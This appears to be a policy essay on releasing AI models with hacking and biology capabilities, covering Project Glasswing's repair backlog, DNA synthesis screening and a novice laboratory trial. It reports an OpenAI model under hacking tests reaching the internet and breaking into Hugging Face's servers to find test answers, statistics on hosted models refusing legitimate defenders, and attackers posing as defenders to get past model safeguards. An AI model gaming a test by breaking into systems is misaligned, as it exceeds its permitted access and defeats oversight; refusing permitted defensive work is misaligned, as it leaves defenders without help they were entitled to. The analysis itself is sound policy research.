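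A new model's marginal risk depends on what it is compared with. If every developer compares its model with the open model that came out a few months earlier, each release looks almost harmless, even if ten such releases together make a dangerous capability available to everyone. A developer acting alone can reasonably take its rivals' models as given, but a government that could restrict all the models at once has to consider their combined effect.

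### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI system broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI later confirmed that the system was its own. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of some of its models, and they had reached the internet and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test answers.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's security team wanted to use AI to help reconstruct an attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The team first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which kept the stolen passwords and other secrets in the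 log from leaving the company, and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

Hugging Face did not name the hosted models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

The incident shows that safeguards on hosted models can block defenders during a real attack, and that an open-weight model can be good enough to use instead. The model Hugging Face used, GLM-5.2, was about four weeks old. If it had been released a few months later, Hugging Face would have had to use an older model, and nobody has tested whether that would have worked.

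A single case can't establish how often this happens or how much time defenders lose. Commey points out that measuring GLM-5.2's contribution would take trials in which comparable teams investigate the same attack with different models. The attacker was a laboratory's own system running with reduced safeguards, so the case doesn't show how quickly criminals or foreign states find substitutes. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a model of their own ready before an attack.

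Hosted models sometimes refuse to help defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 18.9% of those for responding to an attack, 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for making systems harder to break into. They refused students who said they had permission more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%), perhaps because attackers often make the same claim.

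Those figures may not describe current products. The three models dated from 2024, and the researchers counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. The models refused none of the students' requests to analyse logs, the task that Hugging Face's team could not get done. A log full of live malicious code is evidently a harder case than most of what the students submitted.

Developers have tried to solve the problem by checking who their customers are. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the default version of GPT-5.5 is for tasks such as reviewing and patching code, while verified defenders can use the model for work such as malware analysis. In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Soni and Singh reported for Reuters on 22 July that Hugging Face joined only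 after the attack. For a company in that position, the wait for a usable model includes the time needed to learn about the programme, apply and get approval.

That wait is dangerous during an attack. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, wrote for the security training organisation SANS that an exception process is not a fallback, and that security teams should test an open-weight model before they need one.

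### The dispute over slowing defenders

Some security specialists had argued before the attack that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Jaya Baloo, head of security at Aisle, said in a June 2026 Help Net Security interview, *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, that policymakers wrongly assume attackers and defenders start from similar positions. She said defenders are short of time, staff and tools, and have to follow budgets and purchasing rules that don't bind attackers. Large companies can hire people to make up for a missing AI tool, but small firms and public bodies often can't. Baloo compared the restrictions to the 1990s export controls on encryption, which in her view mainly delayed defenders.

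The comparison is only partly convincing. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, whereas a model that finds flaws helps whoever runs it. Baloo also acknowledged that maintainers of free software are struggling with a flood of AI-generated flaw reports, so wider access to AI can add to defenders' work as well as help with it.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that attackers already have open-weight models, which they can retrain to be better at hacking, and are unlikely to rely on hosted models whose developers watch for abuse. Saxe adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more chips and control the software under attack, so they can check it before releasing it. Saxe also says that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses. This implies that a better model adds little to such a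 team's abilities, although it might let the team attack many more organisations at once.

On 1 July, Saxe also observed that there had been no sudden crisis, although attackers had been using AI for years to write deceptive messages. Later that month, the Hugging Face attack became public, and the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). A few cases are far from a crisis, but they make Saxe's observation less reassuring.

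Several people in this debate stand to gain from the policies they recommend. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. His company's business depends on open models. Commey notes that developers of hosted models have a reason to favour restriction, since controlled access brings them revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer.

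The main argument against wide access concerns opportunistic misusers. When the interviewer asked Baloo for the best argument against her own view, she said that elite state hackers already have advanced capabilities, and the worry is that a capable model lets many more people carry out sophisticated attacks. A restriction that doesn't stop a spy agency can still stop a teenager or a small-time fraudster, who can't steal a model's weights or train their own.

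In Commey's formula, opportunists would acquire the capability at a rate close to zero until somebody publishes a good open-weight model. If their rate is 0.05 a year, then after one year release has added 0.95 of the full capability to an opportunist, compared with 0.61 to the defenders and 0.14 to the adversary in the fast-adversary case. Opportunists then gain more from release than either of the two groups that Baloo and Saxe mainly compare. Commey counts opportunistic misuse as a separate yearly cost instead of giving it a rate, but the same reasoning explains why it affected the simulation's results so strongly.

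The harm these people would do is the hardest quantity to estimate. Few criminals rushed to use GPT-2, and many frauds were never limited by a shortage of text. Hacking may be different, because a model that can carry out a whole attack replaces skill that most criminals lack. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers feared GLM-5.2 would have this effect. The model cost about half as much to run as the American models it rivalled. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. Neither report gave a figure for how many new attackers the models had created.

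The reply also weakens as open models improve. An opportunist's rate is near zero only while no downloadable model is good enough for the crime. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, but by October anyone could download it. Withholding an American model from opportunists therefore delays them by months, until they too have a substitute.

Much of the dispute is about hosted models, which let a developer try to separate opportunists from defenders without publishing any weights. Saxe wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, but also to offer their best hacking capabilities widely through hosted models, with monitoring and quick action against abuse. Opportunists would then have to work while being monitored, and most defenders would get the tools they need. But a developer often can't tell opportunists from defenders. Soni and Singh report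 that in recent attacks hackers successfully passed their work off to models as legitimate defense.

*The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) proposes full-strength access for verified defenders at government agencies, infrastructure operators and approved contractors. The proposal includes a record of everything they do and a fast way to enrol more defenders in an emergency. Ondrejka's company sells AI planning software to the military and has a declared interest in the rules. Ondrejka concedes that intruders can steal a verified user's credentials and insiders can misuse them. A list of approved organisations would also leave out many of the small firms that Baloo worries about.

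Ondrejka would judge such a scheme by how long an authorised defender waits for the best available tool. According to Ondrejka, nobody in the United States measures this. It is similar to the mean wait $1/\lambda$ for defenders in Commey's model.

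## Repairing software before attackers have the same model

Early access to a powerful model protects people only once defenders have used it to fix software. They have to find a flaw, confirm that it is real, write a fix (a patch), release it and get people to install it. A computer stays open to attack until the patch is installed, and the slowest step limits how fast that happens. In the simple model of harm, a tool that finds flaws ten times faster hardly changes the rate $k$ if the people who write the patches are already overworked.

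### The defender's chance of finishing first

Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender-first window works. Commey assumes that a developer gives a defender the model today and releases it to everyone after $w$ years. The defender deploys protection at a rate of $m$ a year, and an adversary finds a substitute for the model at a rate of $s$ a year. The window succeeds only if the defender deploys protection before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release.

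The chance that the adversary still has no substitute after $t$ years is $e^{-st}$, and the probability density of the defender finishing at that moment is $me^{-mt}$. Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives

$$\int_0^w me^{-mt}e^{-st}\,dt=\frac{m}{m+s}\left(1-e^{-(m+s)w}\right).$$

The fraction $m/(m+s)$ is the defender's chance of finishing first if there were no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

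Suppose the defender needs two years on average ($m = 0.5$), the adversary needs three months ($s = 4$) and the window lasts one year. The defender then has an 11% chance of finishing first. If the defender needs about five months ($m = 2.5$) and the adversary four ($s = 3$), the chance is 45%. Even an endless window would add less than a percentage point in either case, because the adversary usually has a substitute well before the year is over. Doubling the defender's speed in the second case, from $m = 2.5$ to $m = 5$, would raise the chance from 45% to 62%.

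The formula counts a patch that arrives a day late as a complete failure, although it would still stop every later attack. In that respect it understates the value of the window. But it also treats deployment as a single event that could happen at any moment, and a chain of steps rarely finishes very early. If five equal steps make up the same average wait, and each must finish before the next begins, the chance in a long window is

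$$\left(\frac{5m}{5m+s}\right)^5.$$

That lowers the 45% to 34%, and the 11% to under 1%.

### Secret flaws and secret models

Security researchers had a similar timing problem long before AI could find flaws, because they keep a new flaw secret to give the software's maker time to write a patch. If they wait too long to publish, the maker has less reason to hurry and other people have more time to find the flaw. Arora, Telang and Xu, whose work Commey builds on, derived the best publication delay for society. In Commey's version, the adversary's substitute replaces someone else finding the flaw, and the defenders' deployment replaces the maker's patch.

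The usual practice is to publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, explains that the delay gives users time to update.

Keeping a flaw secret for ninety days while it is fixed helps much less if other people's AI tools find it in week three. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has seen this happen several times and now releases fixes more often instead of saving them up. Leaks can also cut short the time for repairs. The research firm Calif had agreed to keep quiet about a flaw in PHP and another in Java, both widely used to run websites, but details of each got out early and the makers had to rush out their fixes, according to Hackaday.

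The right delay is harder to choose for the spread of a model than for the disclosure of a single software flaw. A flaw is usually in one maker's software, and that maker can say when the patch is ready. A model can expose flaws in thousands of programs, whose makers will finish their patches at very different times.

### Project Glasswing

The main real-world test of giving defenders a model first began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that make or run important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and the Linux Foundation, but did not release it to the public. About 50 partners took part at first. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare that the first group had barely covered (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

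Outsiders disagreed about whether the restriction was justified. Willison (2026) supported it on launch day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was more sceptical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project a fantastic PR move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic had not released enough detail for anyone to check its claims.

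In the first month or so, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. The Swedish report *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, from etn.se, adds that 180 of the 271 were severe and that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox flaws in April, compared with a previous record of 31.

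Mozilla's result is the best evidence that a head start can lead to repairs. Anthropic reported how many flaws the partners found in total but not how many they fixed. The 10,000 flaws are therefore a measure of the repair work the partners faced, and can't be used to measure how much safer their users became.

### Where the repairs queued

Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source software. Anyone can read and reuse this code, and volunteers often maintain it. For this software, the company does count repairs. The table combines its May report, the same-day counts that Openwall (2026) preserved on its website, and the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated in November.

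| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Confirming flaws required people and was slower than finding them. Anthropic hired six security firms to reproduce each problem and judge its severity, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, or about one in six. They judged 6,009 to be real, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic acknowledges that it lacked the capacity to report many others.

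Someone else may find a flaw before it is reported. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, warned in June that attackers might discover and use some of the flaws Anthropic had found before Anthropic reported them. Defenders did rediscover some of these flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

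Reported flaws then had to wait for patches. As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked it to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. If that average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the flaws that were still waiting and so understates how long patching takes.

Between the counts of 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and they patched about three. The unpatched backlog tripled. Dividing the 532 patches made in those five and a half months by the average backlog gives an annual repair rate of roughly 0.4, or an average wait of two and a half years. With $m = 0.4$, a six-month window and an adversary who needs six months on average ($s = 2$), Commey's formula gives a 12% chance that a patch will exist in time, not counting the time users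 take to install it.

The real chance may be higher. Some reports describe harmless behaviour that maintainers will never patch, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. Many reports were also new in November, which lowers the rate if patches usually take a few months. Still, repair would have to be several times faster than the counts suggest for most flaws to have a patch within six months.

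Companies that repair their own code can move much faster because they do not have to persuade a volunteer to accept a report. Anthropic claims that customers of Claude Security, a product that uses its publicly available models rather than Mythos Preview, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

### Disputed counts

An outside analysis, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found even fewer repairs. It counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, with only 15 new fixes since September. But the dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period. Garrity, who did both VulnCheck analyses, noticed in September that the two counts disagreed and that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk. The ledger may be out of date, so the claim that fixes had stalled may be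 too strong. By either count, maintainers had patched at most about an eighth of the flaws reported to them.

Garrity's point about severity is more damaging. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic's headline counts of serious flaws may therefore be too high where they rely on Claude's ratings. Fewer urgent flaws would make the backlog less dangerous, but maintainers would still have to read every report to find the urgent ones.

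Anthropic reports an accuracy rate of 94.2%, but this includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to its *About this dashboard*. The rate covers only findings that security firms reviewed. By November, Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without that review.

### Getting the patch installed

The largest gap in the evidence on Glasswing is whether people have installed the patches. Anthropic warns that its count of patches doesn't show this, and it gives no figure for installations. A patch that a maintainer has released may still be missing from most of the computers that need it.

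How quickly a fix arrives depends heavily on the product. In October, a company that vouches for the identity of websites turned out to have made guessable secret keys, which would have let a criminal impersonate any site. Hackaday reports that Google pushed a block to Chrome within two hours, and Mozilla blocked the company's certificates in under three. Most other software that relied on the keys had no equally fast way to receive an update. Fixing the November flaw in Java requires replacing every copy of Java that has it, including copies packaged inside other software, and a common type of scanner for outdated components can't detect the flaw.

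Administrators also have good reasons not to install every update immediately. A Windows security update in April could make some servers restart repeatedly, and Microsoft had to issue another update to fix the problem, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Testing avoids such accidents but takes time, and there are now far more patches to test. Microsoft averaged about 100 fixes a month in 2025, but released more than 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November.

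Other parts of the system are short of capacity too. The US standards agency NIST adds technical details to the public catalogue of known flaws, which helps administrators decide what to fix first. It did this for 42,000 flaws in 2025, but in 2026 it began prioritizing flaws that attackers already use and flaws in critical software or software the federal government runs. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished checking them. Those customers get patches sooner but have to test them themselves.

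Speed matters more once a patch is public, because attackers can study the patch to learn what to look for. According to the same Help Net Security roundup, Google found that at least one group of attackers now uses AI to turn new patches into working attacks with no human involved. If that becomes common, a repair programme that releases thousands of patches could temporarily endanger people who are slow to install them.

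### Who was left out

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced security tools, but Glasswing had about 200 partners after its June expansion. Starting small made sense because a flaw fixed by Apple or Microsoft protects a great many people, and each extra partner is another place from which the model could leak. Anthropic estimates that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

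Open-source maintainers often had the most to fix and the least help. For example, the team behind curl, a data-transfer program with about 20 billion installations, was promised early access to Mythos Preview, etn.se reports, but a month passed without it. Someone who already had access then ran the model on curl's code for them. The model reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but the team agreed with only one, which was mild.

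The result was small partly because the team had already used other AI tools to fix two or three hundred bugs over the previous eight to ten months. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, concluded that the excitement over Mythos was mainly marketing. But his evidence comes from one unusually well-checked program, and Mozilla's experience was very different.

In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans code for maintainers who are willing to sort through the results themselves. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes one email on 5 November that listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Stenberg soon reviewed 34 of them, found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed six, all of low severity.

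The service gives small projects something they lacked, and curl had asked to join. Stenberg, curl's maintainer, also thinks somebody else would probably have found and reported the same problems. But the service moves the slow work of confirming reported flaws from paid security firms to maintainers, who can't simply refuse it. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) argues that AI-assisted reports are now mostly accurate, and that ignoring a real flaw because a machine found it would betray the program's users. Jaya Baloo told Help Net Security in June that Stenberg was taking a month off from reviewing reports to get back to development.

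If maintainers receive a model's findings but a restriction keeps them from using the model, they have more work and no added capacity to do it. Funding people to check reports and write patches would probably help them more than access to the model alone. Anthropic has begun to support Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers sort bug reports, and now provides suggested patches with many of its findings. Techzine reported that Anthropic also loosened its rules so that partners could share their findings with regulators and open-source maintainers.

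### Gold Eagle and GPT-6 Cyber

On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run jointly with industry. It collects software flaws that people have found using AI, checks them, decides which are most urgent and passes them to government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. This could prevent several teams from confirming the same flaw and get urgent findings to the right people sooner. Gold Eagle doesn't write patches for volunteer maintainers or install them in hospitals. Commey notes that the White House said intake and prioritising had begun, but gave no repair times or measure of harm prevented.

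Government access can also shorten the time other defenders have to repair software. An order that President Trump signed on 2 June asks developers to voluntarily share certain models with the government up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to R&D World (2026). If rivals will have a substitute in six months, other defenders lose up to a sixth of their head start, unless the developer starts the government's review earlier to compensate.

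In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted defenders only, after its automated system found and patched hundreds of flaws in Linux during a demonstration. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) lists Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the users. All three had already used Mythos Preview. O'Shei, a developer who teaches programming in Paris, considers the restriction practical but worries about independent maintainers, who receive the reports these tools generate but have no corporate security budget to deal with them.

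GPT-6 Cyber may help where Glasswing was slowest, if its patches are good enough for maintainers to accept with little work. Counting the patches it writes won't show whether it helps, because maintainers still have to check that each patch closes the flaw without breaking something else, and users still have to install it.

### When others caught up

The length of the head start Glasswing gave defenders depends on the ability in question. Schneier's criticism is strongest on finding flaws, where defenders had hardly any head start because other tools could do it before April. Curl's repairs show this, and Anthropic acknowledged in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws.

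Mythos Preview had a clearer lead in turning flaws into working attacks. AISI reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in hacking ability that same month, but OpenAI also reserved its specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for approved partners. Attackers therefore couldn't openly buy either company's least restricted hacking model.

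Open-weight models took longer. In July Kimi K3 was still well short of the best closed models, especially on browser flaws. Barry's October estimate of GLM-5.3's lag would make it about as good as the leading models of March or April. If so, an open-weight match for Mythos Preview arrived around October at the earliest, after a head start of about six months. But Barry's estimate averages many kinds of hacking test, so GLM-5.3 may still fall short of Mythos Preview at the most difficult attacks. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

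State agencies may have had a substitute for Mythos Preview sooner, and they don't always need one. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a previously unknown flaw in VMware's vCenter, which manages companies' servers, from at least early September. Broadcom, which owns VMware, released a patch more than two months later. As a founding Glasswing partner, Broadcom had had five months of access to Mythos Preview without fixing the flaw. This case doesn't show how many other flaws Broadcom fixed, or whether either side used AI on this one.

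### Whether attacks increased

The available counts show no surge in the number of flaws attackers exploit. VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, which Garrity discussed on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), show a sharp rise in newly catalogued flaws but no growth from a year earlier in the number exploited. By mid-November, the catalogue had gained roughly 95,000 entries in 2026. Only about 200 of them were on the list of flaws known to be exploited that is kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

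This is weak evidence about the end of the head start, because the half-year figures stop before any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview. The figures also count exploited flaws rather than victims, so attackers could do far more damage in a year without the count changing. In November one attacker used a single flaw in Optimizely, a service for testing website designs, to plant malicious code on the sites of 178 organisations.

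VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it could trace to Anthropic. Garrity took this as a sign that the project had been overhyped, but a repair programme is supposed to find flaws before attackers can use them. We would expect a count this low whether defenders had fixed the other flaws in time or attackers had never wanted them. Attackers use only about one flaw in 500 across the whole catalogue, so most of these flaws would probably have done no harm even if nobody had fixed them.

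For the same reason, attackers would exploit only a few of the flaws in a backlog of 4,458. If defenders could tell which ones, they could fix those first and safely leave most of the others. They currently choose largely by looking at which flaws attackers already use. A cheap model that writes working attacks could make many neglected flaws worth exploiting, and past attacks would then be a poor guide.

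### Evidence that the window prevented harm

To show that Glasswing prevented attacks, researchers would need to know when a partner found each flaw, when the maker released a patch, when most users had installed it, when anyone else found the same flaw, and when attackers first used it. The head start would have worked for a given flaw if most users had installed the patch before an outsider found it. Commey likewise argues that without records of who received a model and how soon protection was in use, nobody can distinguish a defensive head start from privileged access that protected no one.

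Anthropic has built part of such a record. For each finding in its ledger, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. Outsiders can later use the hash to check that the company hasn't changed those details. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries. The dates are harder to check than the details, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and they can be earlier than the day it published the hash.

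The June expansion also allows a useful comparison. About 50 organisations had Mythos Preview from April, and about 150 others got it roughly two months later. If the early group suffered fewer successful attacks through flaws in its products during and after those two months than it had before, that would suggest the extra time helped. Simply comparing the two groups' totals would be misleading, because Anthropic did not choose the groups at random and the first included some of the world's largest software companies.

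A more direct test will be possible once an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview. In a closed laboratory, researchers could run the open-weight model on the April 2026 versions of important programs and on the versions that hospitals, banks and power companies have installed by then. Flaws that it finds only in the April versions would be ones that defenders fixed before attackers had that model. Researchers would then have to subtract the repairs that defenders would have made anyway with ordinary tools, which for curl were nearly all of them.

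## Biological misuse and defences that take years to build

Nobody can distribute a biological defence as fast as a software fix. When people discovered that a company had made guessable keys for websites, Google protected Chrome users within two hours. But workers have to manufacture masks and fit air filters, and nurses have to vaccinate people one at a time. A software maker can also fix a particular flaw permanently, while people remain vulnerable to disease and a new germ may need a new vaccine.

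A downloaded model stays usable throughout the years it takes to build such defences. OpenAI says it can make its hosted GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of risky requests from users it has flagged as potentially dangerous, but it could not do this with a downloaded copy.

Biological misuse is also hard to detect by inspection. Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, points out that biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier. Governments have never agreed on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

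### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens its orders compares each one with a list of dangerous sequences, checks who the customer is, and holds back anything suspicious. Good advice from an AI model doesn't get a person past these checks if they still have to buy the DNA.

DNA synthesis screening has taken about 25 years to get this far in the United States. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists made a virus from synthetic DNA. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and DNA companies used it voluntarily. The government first tied its research funding to screening in April 2024, according to the US health department's ASPR page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.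 In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace those rules.

The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy's requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. A federal standards agency will test the screening software and try to get dangerous orders past it. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that approved software hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

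Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to cover the whole market early in its next term and to give the Commerce Department one year to write the rules.

Foreign suppliers are another gap, because a single lax supplier can undo everyone else's screening. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, because foreign companies that want American customers may adopt American rules without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

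Monrad and colleagues (2026) work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity projects. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened, and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would be stopped 72% of the time. A buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen would never be stopped, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that information hard to find.

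The screening software existed early on, so most of the 25 years were spent persuading people to adopt it. Engineers can also improve the software quickly. In October 2025 researchers showed that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could evade it in computer tests. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the screening companies shipped fixes before the study appeared. By 2026, industry was not the main obstacle either. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

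Screening may get weaker while governments are still adopting it. Monrad and colleagues say that new laboratory techniques mean screening is no longer enough by itself, and that AI agents may defeat many current checks unless suppliers update them. If that continues, they are prepared to give screening a lower priority. Their 2030 target also depends on securing the machines that print DNA in laboratories, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on this full-time.

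### Detection, equipment, clean air and vaccines

The other defences limit the damage after someone has released a germ. Toner suggests expanding the systems that detect outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment, and preparing to produce vaccines and treatments quickly. Better ventilation and air filters could also slow diseases that spread through indoor air. Toner doesn't say how long these defences would take to build, and she notes that she is not an expert and means her list only as a sketch.

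Masks could probably be ready first, because a government can buy them as soon as it has the money, provided factories have spare capacity. A detection network would probably take longer, since it needs laboratories, trained staff and somebody to act on its warnings. Cleaner air would probably come last, because it requires work on a great many buildings, each with an owner who has to agree to pay.

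Vaccines are the hardest defence to schedule. Researchers can't finish a vaccine against a particular engineered germ until they know what the germ is. Covid-19 vaccines arrived unusually fast, but only after the virus had spread around the world. Toner therefore favours vaccines and drugs that work against many germs, such as a universal flu vaccine, together with factories that can switch quickly to a new product. The amount of work needed to build the factories is known, but research on a universal flu vaccine may not succeed by any given date.

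Unlike screening, these defences work however the attacker got the germ. They also protect against natural epidemics, so a government would have reason to pay for them even if AI turned out to add little risk.

### What each delay leaves time for

Suppose a company had shown on 5 November 2026, the day the new screening policy came out, that its model could help with a biological attack. Suppose also that an open-weight equivalent would normally follow four months later, the average gap Epoch AI measured in early 2026. The table shows how far American screening would have got by the time that capability spread, if everyone kept to the current timetable.

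| Added delay | Date of spread | State of screening |
|---|---|---|
| None | March 2027 | Federal policy published but not in full force |
| 6 months | September 2027 | Full force still a month away |
| 2 years | March 2029 | Federally funded buyers covered for over a year; rules for all US suppliers possible if Congress acts in early 2027 |
| 5 years | March 2032 | Two years past Sentinel Bio's target date |

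The timetable is optimistic. If full enforcement slipped by 15 months, as the policy's publication did, it would begin in January 2029, and a two-year delay would last barely long enough to reach that date.

Any such comparison is guesswork for the physical defences. Six months is probably enough to approve a budget and order equipment that factories already make. In two years, a determined government might fill a stockpile and get a basic detection network running. Five years might be enough to build new vaccine factories and improve the air in many hospitals and schools, though probably not in most buildings. If a government spends the first 18 months of a two-year delay arguing over the budget, it has only six months left to build.

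### A laboratory trial with novices

Much of the early evidence that AI could help people misuse biology came from written tests. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A beginner with the same answers might still fail in the lab, because much laboratory skill comes from practice.

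Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the participants spent eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory working on tasks that together simulated producing a virus. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off.

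The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

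The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the tasks proved much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues pooled the trial's five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly hindered people or doubled their chance of success, but a much larger effect is unlikely. The researchers devised this analysis after the main result was in, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. But it fits another finding. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, a larger share of people reached the step with AI than without it.

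The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials and join the separate tasks into one project, none of which the trial required of its participants. But an attacker could also work for longer than eight weeks and study in the evenings, which the trial forbade.

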